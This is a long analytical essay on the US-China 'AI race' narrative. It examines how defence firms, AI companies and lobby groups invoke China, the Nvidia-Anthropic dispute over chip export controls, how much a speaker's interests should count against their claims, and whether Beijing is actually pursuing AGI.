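Companies that sell to the military cited China as a reason for the government to spend more. The Intercept (2019) reported that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the surveillance and defence company Anduril, had called for a national AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. He argued that America had "dictated the rules" on nuclear weapons only because it was ahead. He had also complained that technology companies were reluctant to put their best AI engineers to work for the armed forces. In 2018 Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI. Peter Thiel, an investor in Anduril, made an argument similar to Luckey's.

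These people had something to sell, but the government was also asking for help. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, called on private technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned them about China's ambitions. So even the defence industry advocates with the most to gain were partly repeating what the government, their customer, had told them.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on how the country should respond. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Its fifteen members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, as well as former officials and academics. In its 2021 final report, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, the commission wrote that "if the United States does not act", the country "will likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade".

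The commission's recommendations included a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the department and commercial AI suppliers. Several commissioners worked for companies that could expect to be among those suppliers. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024. Bloomberg Government estimated a much higher $5 billion for research and development in 2020, so the two evidently count different things. By Transformer's figures, the request a little more than doubled, well short of a fivefold rise.

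Some of what the commission said was unwelcome to large technology companies. As the AI Now Institute points out, the commissioners called the concentration of AI in a few companies a "threat" to American competitiveness. They complained that the enormous cost of computing left start-ups with "narrowing paths to growth", and that commercial priorities were setting the country's technological direction. AI Now objects to the commissioners' remedy, which was to blend public and private resources. The companies with the most private resources to contribute were the same ones the commissioners had criticised.

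The commission closed in October 2021, but Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued its work at the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project. They modelled it on a Cold War study project that the Rockefeller family sponsored in 1956. At the new organisation, they wrote that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its lead, and that technology platforms were "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". On AI rules they favoured "non-regulatory approaches to governance", but did not say clearly what those were.

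In August 2023 Schmidt founded White Stork, a military start-up that develops AI attack drones for Ukraine to use against Russia. This gave him a commercial interest in military AI, but he founded it more than two years after the commission reported. The company is therefore better evidence that he acts on his stated views than that he stated them to sell drones.

### The dispute over chips

The companies that talk about beating China disagree most about chips. Under Biden, those who wanted to keep chips from China were winning. WIRED traced the main work on export controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, the research group that counted race language in the press, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at the security commission and had researched existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse, at the University of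 Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers at the White House.

Open Philanthropy funded CSET, the think tank RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances the foundation, which focuses partly on global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. Its network influenced policy, but the usual charge of commercial self-interest fits it badly because the foundation did not sell chips or compete for defence contracts. It does have ties to AI companies, however: it once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

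The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that this group's warnings of catastrophe helped the industry, regardless of motive. If AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic, it looks essential to keep it from China and for an American company to build it first. AI Now thinks these warnings exaggerate what AI can do. But the argument for export controls can also rest on much less dramatic assumptions, such as that advanced chips make better weapons.

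Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been a prominent advocate of tighter controls. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described an "entente strategy", crediting a draft from RAND. Allied democracies would expand their AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, or face a military with much better AI.

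This policy would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Amodei has a commercial interest in it. Nvidia's interest in the opposite policy is more direct, because export controls stop it from selling its most profitable products in a very large market. The company has called the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, has also resisted stricter controls. Its president was the lobbyist who had dismissed fears of a Chinese edge in AI as hysteria some years earlier.

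The AI Now Institute calls the race narrative a "double-edged sword" for parts of the industry. Oracle, which builds data centres, was as unhappy as Nvidia with Biden's last set of chip rules. Nvidia has meanwhile promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workers. A government that takes this advice will need many chips, and Nvidia is the leading supplier. So Nvidia can sell chips both for the race between the United States and China and to countries worried about depending on either of them.

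Under Trump, Nvidia's side has had more success, and people with industry connections hold several important posts. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President JD Vance once worked at one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. These gifts were a small part of the record $239 million the fund raised. They probably bought access, if they bought anything, and they don't explain why the administration preferred one technology company's chip policy to another's.

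### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In early 2025, the White House invited comments on what would become its AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. The company wrote that Trump's policies could ensure that American-led AI "continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

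The connection with China is clearer in some of the proposals than in others. Training and running more powerful models takes data centres, so a country that can't build them quickly may well fall behind. Wider use of AI in government might make the country stronger too, although it would also make OpenAI richer.

The copyright proposal takes more steps to justify. OpenAI wanted the law on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, to cover the training of AI models. The argument is presumably that Chinese developers will train on whatever they can find, so American developers who have to pay or ask permission would be at a disadvantage. This isn't absurd, but it would justify relaxing almost any law that Chinese companies ignore. It also leaves out the possibility that the government could help American developers pay for the material. The AI Now Institute cites the copyright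 request as a sign of how much OpenAI had begun to base its policy arguments on national security.

OpenAI had already removed a ban on military uses of its technology in January 2024. Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security work that November, and in February 2025 Google dropped its long-standing commitment not to let its AI be used for weapons and surveillance. A company can't easily present itself as essential to national defence while refusing to work with the military. The companies changed their policies and their language together, though it's hard to tell whether they adopted the language to win contracts or came to believe it.

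The administration published its plan in July 2025. It promised to speed up AI infrastructure construction and government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon, remove regulatory barriers and discourage state AI laws. Much of this matched what OpenAI had asked for, but Just Security reviewed the submissions and found that infrastructure, federal preemption of state laws and wider domestic adoption of AI were common themes among them. The plan does not show whether OpenAI persuaded the White House or whether both already wanted the same things.

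Before the White House released the plan, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, predicted that it would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". In remarks the institute republished, she told reporters that whenever critics asked about jobs, air, water and children, the answer would be "But what about China?"

### Advertising and election money

Companies have also paid to put the race narrative in front of voters. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post that told him, "America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

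In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned in advertisements on Facebook and television that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to "protect America's competitive edge". Meta also received money for showing the advertisements on Facebook. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

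In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists. Kelly responded that Chinese propagandists were running a "co-ordinated push" to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were falling for it. This goes further than saying that regulation would help China, because it treats people who want regulation as having been fooled by a foreign government. Many of them may want it because they live near a proposed data centre.

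In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections so long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has launched two super PACs of its own. One focuses on AI policy in California, and the other supports candidates for state office who share Meta's views.

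The committees may not have spent all the money they have raised. It's also too early to say what they have achieved, because Americans don't vote in the midterm elections until November 2026. Even if most of their candidates won, the result would be hard to interpret, because committees like to support candidates who are likely to win anyway. The committees might also have influence when their candidates lose, since a legislator who fears an expensive campaign against her may drop a bill even if no one runs an advertisement.

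Sponsors may have good reason to think they need a patriotic argument. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and a Pew Research Center finding that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. If voters dislike a product, its makers may do better by talking about a foreign rival instead of the product. That plausibly explains the advertising. But the article also treats the Chinese threat as "nothing more than a performative manipulation", which nobody could establish by studying American advertisements.

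### From fewer rules to public support

In 2019 AI Now reported that the loudest promoters of the AI race narrative were in the technology industry and the US defence establishment. It said they used the narrative to call for faster development and to oppose those who wanted slower, more deliberate development with stronger rules. By 2023 AI Now had found people also using the narrative to oppose antitrust and privacy law and to support public spending on AI. It called the race "perhaps" the most productive argument for that spending.

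The National AI Research Resource shows how such spending might help the largest companies even when its designers intend the opposite. The government planned to give researchers around the country access to shared data and computing power so they would depend less on big companies. But the planners relied on partnerships with private business, and in its 2023 analysis the AI Now Institute expected the government to rent the computers from the companies that already dominated the market. The director of a Stanford institute that claims credit for the idea saw no need for the government to build its own computers, since commercial cloud providers were "already doing the innovation".

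In 2025, the AI Now Institute named the next stage "AI arms race 2.0". By its account, companies at first invoked China mainly to keep the government from intervening, and now invoke it to get the government's help through investment, subsidies and export controls that handicap foreign competitors. The Biden administration began providing this help but attached some conditions, such as using renewable energy and complying with security measures. The Trump administration removed the conditions and made "global AI dominance" official policy.

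The change is less clear-cut than the name suggests. Altman was already asking for billions in 2017, according to the New Yorker, and Luckey wanted a national AI programme in 2019. Companies were still citing China to fight state regulation in 2025. The biggest change seems to have been that the government became more willing to grant their requests.

The AI Now Institute thinks the result is an industry that is "too strategically important" to fail, as well as too big. People call a bank too big to fail when its collapse would hurt so many others that the government would have to rescue it. The bank can then take greater risks, because it keeps any profits while the public covers much of any loss. AI companies may already be approaching this position through their size alone. In AI Now's 2025 account, seven technology companies made up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large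 American companies, and owed much of this to the AI boom.

The race narrative gives the government a second reason to rescue a failing AI company. If AI companies are national assets in a contest with China, letting one fail looks like giving ground to an enemy, even if its failure would do little damage to the wider economy. Investors who expect the government to think this way will lend more readily, so the companies can build more than they could otherwise afford.

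The government can also help companies before they are in trouble. It can buy AI products, which guarantees some demand, or reassure investors by sharing their risk. AI Now gives the example of sixteen federal sites that the Department of Energy identified for rapid data centre construction. Trump also signed an order in April 2025 to increase coal mining, partly to power data centres. Taxpayers bear some of the cost directly and may also face higher energy bills.

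By November 2025 the AI Now Institute (2025) was arguing in the Wall Street Journal that a "massive" government bailout was already under way through fast-tracked infrastructure, guaranteed contracts and exemptions from regulation. A bailout normally rescues a company that is about to fail, which none of these measures does, so "subsidy" would describe most of them more accurately. The argument about who carries the risk would still hold. Most of the money is private, however. Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI announced with the investment company SoftBank in January 2025, planned to raise $500 billion.

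In 2023, AI Now noted a tension in asking for public support on these grounds. Advocates of the race usually contrast American free enterprise with China's state-directed economy, then recommend that the American state choose an industry, fund it and protect it from competitors. These positions can be consistent, since a country can reasonably use some industrial policy to compete with a rival that uses more. But advocates also need to explain what the public should get in return for its money, and they can't do that by citing competition with China alone.

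The United States has funded AI out of fear of a foreign rival before. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it worried that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now describes the programme as a failure even by its own standards, and observes that it depended on increasing computing power and data, as AI does now. The comparison is a fair warning about spending public money in a panic, but it is weaker as a forecast, because more computing power and data eventually produced much more capable AI, and private companies paid for most of it.

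## Does it matter that the promoters benefit?

The companies that talk most about beating China have often stood to gain when people believed them. That doesn't prove they are insincere or wrong, just as a locksmith who warns his neighbours about burglars may sell more locks and still be both sincere and correct.

### What a speaker's interest shows

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its source, without looking at the evidence for it. A speaker's interest still matters, because a statement is good evidence only if the speaker would probably have said something else had the facts been different.

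An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a senator thinks China is equally likely to be close behind the United States in AI or far behind. An independent analyst would report that China is close 90 per cent of the time if it is, and 20 per cent if it isn't. Her report that China is close should raise the senator's confidence that it is from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent. A company that wants a contract might report the same thing 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 80 per cent if it is false, so its report should raise his confidence only to about 53 per cent.

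So the senator can learn almost nothing from the company's warning, but it gives him no reason to think that China is far behind. Someone who treats such a warning as evidence for the opposite commits the genetic fallacy.

A claim is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, but those interests are usually mixed, which makes this hard to judge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones in some respects. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that many of the claims about the threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", though greater alarm would have helped his case for tighter chip controls. But he also runs Anthropic, whose investors would have been glad to hear that a cheap Chinese rival was no great threat.

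A speaker's interest is also a reason to check the facts he chooses to mention. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg in November 2025 that his company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that senators asked him about this claim at a hearing in December 2026, and that he maintained his statements had been truthful. At the same hearing, he told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

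Both statements can be honest, since a company may find no diversion and later learn of some. But anyone who relied on the first would have underestimated the problem. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, so their figure needs checking too.

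### What Nvidia and Anthropic stand to gain

Huang and Amodei both want the United States to win the AI race. Huang thinks the way to win is to sell chips to China, within limits, and Amodei thinks it is to withhold them.

Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that America "must win the global AI competition" and is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology (the full statement is in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). He argued that if Washington keeps American suppliers out of China, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to grow, and can then sell its chips and standards abroad. He compared this to 5G, the mobile phone technology in which he thinks America let China take the lead. He accepted that national security should rule out some sales, and that America should get the most advanced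 chips first and in the greatest numbers. David Sacks made much the same argument when he was White House AI czar.

Amodei said in Washington in September 2025 that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". After President Trump agreed to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Amodei's reasoning depends on how powerful he expects AI to become. He describes a future data centre as holding a "country of geniuses" and asks which government will control it.

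Nvidia has a clear financial interest in selling to China, though it has earned little from H200 sales there so far. In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to US industry". In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Chinese restrictions had kept the company from selling all the chips that Washington had licensed. Nvidia's interest therefore lies in sales it might make later, if both governments allowed them.

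Sacks's interests match his position less closely, since Meta, Amazon and xAI, in which he had invested, buy large numbers of AI chips and would have to compete with Chinese customers for them.

Anthropic would gain from controls that slow its Chinese competitors. But supporting such controls also carries a risk for Anthropic, because Nvidia supplies its chips and is one of its investors. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's Huang Says Mythos Shows Need for US-China AI Dialogue* reports that Nvidia was investing $10 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to take up to a gigawatt of computing capacity from Nvidia. An adviser concerned only with Anthropic's commercial interests might have told Amodei to let others ask for the controls.

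PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy': Anthropic's CEO takes a potshot at Nvidia* concludes that Anthropic "couched" a worry about revenue as a security concern because few people would listen to a company complaining about lost income. It cites Anthropic's forecast of $70 billion in revenue by 2028. The forecast shows that Anthropic has revenue to protect, but not that Amodei is pretending, because Anthropic could have the same forecast even if selling the chips were as dangerous as he says.

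The two men also disagree about facts that other people can check. Huang says chips are "abundantly available in China", and that Anthropic trained Mythos, one of its most capable models, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. Amodei says DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have publicly blamed a shortage of Nvidia chips for holding them back, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says US 'Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea'*. Each man's account suits his company. But if Huang is right that chips are abundant in China, Nvidia's chips would add less to what China can already do, and Chinese developers would also have less reason to become dependent on them.

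The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of whether chip sales create dependence than anything either company says. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that America wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to its technology. Chinese officials then told developers not to buy the chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). This counts against the hope that sales will create lasting dependence. It doesn't show that the controls are wise, because a government set on making its own chips may do so whether or not Washington allows sales.

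### Opposite conclusions from one premise

One might take the dispute as proof that each company starts with the policy that benefits it financially and then finds an argument for it. If "America must win" can support both selling chips and withholding them, the companies' positions seem to depend on their interests rather than on that premise.

The simpler reason Huang and Amodei disagree is that they mean different things by winning. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan acknowledged that the country needs a "metric for winning" and proposed market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. Nvidia is talking about a diffusion race and Anthropic about a race to the most capable AI. Each draws a sensible conclusion from its own premise, so they could disagree even if both are sincere.

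Self-interest may still influence which definition a company chooses. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, agrees with Huang about the value of spreading American technology, though she accepts that the most advanced chips should stay under control. So the two chipmakers prefer the definition that supports selling chips, while a company that competes with Chinese developers prefers the one that supports holding those developers back. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it covers only three companies.

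Financial interest also doesn't explain the timing of companies' statements. In March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI plan, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World. Chipmakers had as much to gain from such sales then as they did a few months later, when the policy changed and executives began to defend it openly. They may have changed their minds, or they may have been waiting until it was safe to speak. Either way, an observer could not have predicted what they would say from their financial interests alone.

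Other people use the race to argue for things unrelated to chips. At the same event where Krishnan spoke, Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulating AI safety. Navrina Singh, who runs a company called Credo AI that sells software for governing AI, argued that America would fall behind unless people trusted its AI, and that this trust requires good governance. Axios called the race an "all-purpose card". That seems right, and the premise only needs to be vague for people to use it this way.

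### Believers with nothing to sell

Politicians also use the race narrative against the companies that profit from it, which suggests that it isn't only a sales technique. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused Nvidia of a disregard for national security that "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Former officials from Trump's first administration had already condemned the renewed sale of a weaker Nvidia chip as a "strategic misstep". The US government takes a quarter of the proceeds from sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, so officials who oppose those sales are also turning down public revenue.

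Phenomenal World, which is hostile to both sides, calls the China hawks "true believers in a grand struggle" and contrasts them with the business leaders around Trump. That seems a fair description of many of the hawks, but being sincere doesn't make them disinterested. Moolenaar's committee exists to investigate threats from China, and it would matter less if people thought China posed few threats.

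A commercial explanation is an even worse fit for the university researchers and philanthropy-funded think tanks behind the chip controls. Transformer accepts that some promoters are sincere. It also treats Anthropic as a partial exception, contrasting the company's "worldview" with Nvidia's resistance to the controls. But Anthropic's worldview would also be profitable if the controls worked.

Support for rules that restrict a company's own business would be stronger evidence of sincerity. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia backed legislation to give the Commerce Department clear authority for its rules limiting the use of advanced chips over the cloud. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* adds that the company will require cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where its chips are. Nvidia could lose some business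 because of these measures. But it announced them the day before Congress questioned its chief executive, when almost any company would have wanted to look cooperative, so they are weak evidence of what it believes.

### The critics have interests too

Open Philanthropy has paid for some of the thinking behind the chip controls and some of the criticism of it, so a reader can't tell from the funding which is right. Open Philanthropy funds both Transformer and the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist.

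The AI Now Institute wants stronger antitrust law and tighter limits on large technology companies, and would have reasons to want them even if China had no AI industry. Its opinion that the Chinese threat is exaggerated is therefore weak evidence about China, as Palantir's opinion is for the same reason. Its collection of what executives told Congress is much better evidence, because anyone can look up the quotations.

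Critics with opposed politics sometimes reach similar conclusions. Phenomenal World draws on a century-old critique of imperialism and describes American AI exports as predatory. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, attributes American leadership to open markets and wants more exports. Both think the chip controls have failed to stop China. Their agreement is slightly stronger evidence than agreement between allies would be, though they may be relying on the same few news reports.

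Mueller also describes something very like the genetic fallacy when he complains that a scandal about Huang took the place of any debate about whether the controls work. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid reports of an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, and was reinstated a little over a week later. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that he denies believing she was a spy, and that Trump said the attorney general had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Mueller is right that Huang's private life has no bearing on whether the controls work. But he then attributes the controls partly to American companies that want protection from foreign competitors, which is also an argument about motives. He doesn't rely on it, though, and argues separately that AI is mostly civilian and that the controls push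 Chinese companies towards local suppliers.

The Chinese government also has an interest in this debate, because Americans who believed there was no race might relax export controls and worry less about Chinese technology. Official Chinese assurances are therefore weak evidence, and what the country spends and builds is a better guide. But Beijing's interest is complicated, since it has restricted purchases of chips that Washington agreed to sell. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that the state-run Global Times quoted a Chinese expert who warned that tighter compliance could make Nvidia "gradually lose its competitive edge". Huang makes a similar argument, and its appearance in a Chinese newspaper doesn't make it wrong.

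### A charge that does not depend on motives

Motives are hard to prove even for investigators with the power to demand answers, and a critic who has only advertisements and speeches to go on is unlikely to do better. House members questioned Huang for more than eleven hours on 1 December, and senators questioned him two days later. They reached different conclusions. Moolenaar came away calling him "very naive", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). Another Republican chairman, Brian Mast, saw "a willful blindness", and Senator Elizabeth Warren told Huang that he had "lied to the public".

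Critics of the race narrative can argue that it serves the companies' interests without accusing the companies of bad faith. Nvidia made the same kind of charge against its own opponents when it welcomed the H200 decision, accusing those who objected of "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". It granted that they meant well and criticized the effect of their actions.

Their version would go roughly as follows. Suppose a hundred analysts hold a range of honest opinions about China, and ten of them believe the danger calls for cheaper data centres and fewer rules. Companies that want those things will hire, fund and publicise those ten. Legislators will then hear from them far more often than from the other ninety, and will get a distorted picture even though nobody has lied. The effect will be greatest for claims that are vague and hard for legislators to check, such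 as "America must win".

If this is right, companies should invoke the race mostly for policies that benefit them financially. The lobbying record fits, including Facebook's defence against a break-up and OpenAI's request on copyright, though Anthropic's willingness to offend its own supplier fits less well. But critics compiled much of that record, and they had little reason to collect counterexamples. A fairer test would take every submission that companies made on a given policy and count how often they cited China to support something that would cost them money.

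## Is China racing the United States to general AI?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the claim that the United States and China are both trying to reach superintelligence first, though he doesn't dispute that they compete over AI. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote. He found that almost everyone who promotes the claim is in the West, and that people in China describe their own AI development differently. In his view, the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

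He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, developed the point in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers consider current AI methods a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. The country's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want the kind of AGI that Silicon Valley describes.

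Others think the two countries are plainly racing. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, counts two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The disagreement is partly about whether "China" means the government, the army or the companies, and the evidence is different for each.

### What the government plans to do with AI

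China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through as many industries and public services as possible. The government announced it in 2024, with a target of integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Liu, who examined the initiative for Transformer, found no mention of AGI or superintelligence. The initiative's most urgent purposes are to grow the economy and cope with demographic change.

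Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the Communist Party has long asked how a technology can serve its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries can gain a great deal by adopting such technologies early, but nobody expects a country to be able to disarm all the others because it had electricity first.

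In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities up to 2030. In it, the planners promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI). *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post that gives the Chinese original, points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. It explains this by saying that the planners probably don't understand what AGI would mean. Liu thinks the cautious wording shows that the government hasn't committed to any particular approach. A government with a secret AGI programme might leave it out of a public plan, so the wording is much better evidence against a declared race than against a hidden one.

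AI in general gets far more attention. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert responses, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of it in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. He sees "striking similarities" with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and use. He also quotes the Chinese planners on winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

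That last phrase is weaker evidence than it looks. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, uses it in an opening chapter about the condition of the whole country, in a passage that doesn't mention AI. The planners think China is in a contest with other major powers, but the phrase doesn't show that they think AGI will decide it.

Readers have disagreed about the plan's tone. The Caixin Global commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI in Its New Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" on AI, but MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, the policy researcher Rebecca Arcesati argues that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose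 technology, so the comparison with electricity may understate how much the leadership expects of it.

These readings are compatible if the government is ambitious about AI but in no hurry to build AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* supports this interpretation. It finds that Beijing is prioritizing broad practical use rather than focusing exclusively on the frontier, though the paper still treats the plan as a warning to the United States and Europe. A government can compete hard to put AI into wide use without joining a race to AGI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction.

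### A phrase with two translations

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Liu translates it more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses. In English, "artificial general intelligence" has come to suggest a machine that can match a person at nearly everything. The Chinese term can mean that too, but it could also describe something much closer to today's chatbots.

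So the translator has to choose between two English terms. The online post uses "general artificial intelligence" for what Beijing is exploring, while Paul Triolo, writing in the DigiChina collection, uses "artificial general intelligence". An American official who reads Triolo's version could easily conclude that Beijing has adopted OpenAI's goal.

Despite the ambiguity, Beijing may mean more than the modest sense of the phrase. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the phrase in its name, and its director, Zhu Songchun, is interested in true AGI, though he doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's best-known prize, the Turing Award, think that AGI must be embodied, or able to act in the physical world as a robot does.

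This makes China's robotics policy harder to interpret. According to Triolo, the new plan places embodied intelligence in the same tier as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Most Chinese robotics work probably has ordinary industrial aims. But if Zhu and Yao are right about how to reach AGI, a country could move towards it through robotics while Americans watched for giant data centres.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, sees a difference in culture as well as vocabulary. He told Liu that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory reaches a frontier and opens a new era for humanity. He doesn't find such a story in most Chinese discussion. This is one expert's impression, but it agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh's findings.

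### Chips and money

China's computing infrastructure is better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI than its officials' statements. Most American developers expect to reach AGI by training models on enormous numbers of chips together. A government that shared this expectation and wanted to get there quickly would gather its best chips in a few places. Liu reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute.

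The new plan includes a National Unified Computing Power Network, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says its purpose is to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had built many data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. By the measure she cites, only about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing happens in the cloud, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. As a result, the scarce chips are scattered among many small sites. A network that uses them more fully would help thousands of businesses run AI, but it would do much less for a single laboratory trying to train a record-breaking model.

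Triolo points out that the planners also want to explore building ultra-large computing clusters. These would be well suited to training frontier models. If the government built them and gave most of the capacity to one or two developers, Liu's argument about compute would no longer hold.

American companies are investing far more in AI than Chinese ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of Brookings contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres with Chinese developers' focus on efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines. The Zhipu comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though, because Zhipu is a start-up, while Alibaba can pay for AI out of its shopping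 and cloud businesses.

The Chinese state also supports the AI industry generously, but none of the funding described here is a budget for AGI. Amadori and colleagues point to an announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI and robotics. Their source is the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, so much of this may be lending that companies will have to repay. Triolo says some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts Beijing's spending on AI and semiconductors in the tens of billions of dollars.

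A more serious objection to the evidence from spending is that China may be spending less because it can't get the chips. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Liu that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Spreading AI through the economy suits the country better, since it has strong industries and plenty of data from particular sectors.

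Anthropic starts from nearly the same facts but draws a more alarming conclusion. It describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories "chasing the frontier", and it thinks a shortage of compute is what limits them. If so, China's restraint might end when the shortage does.

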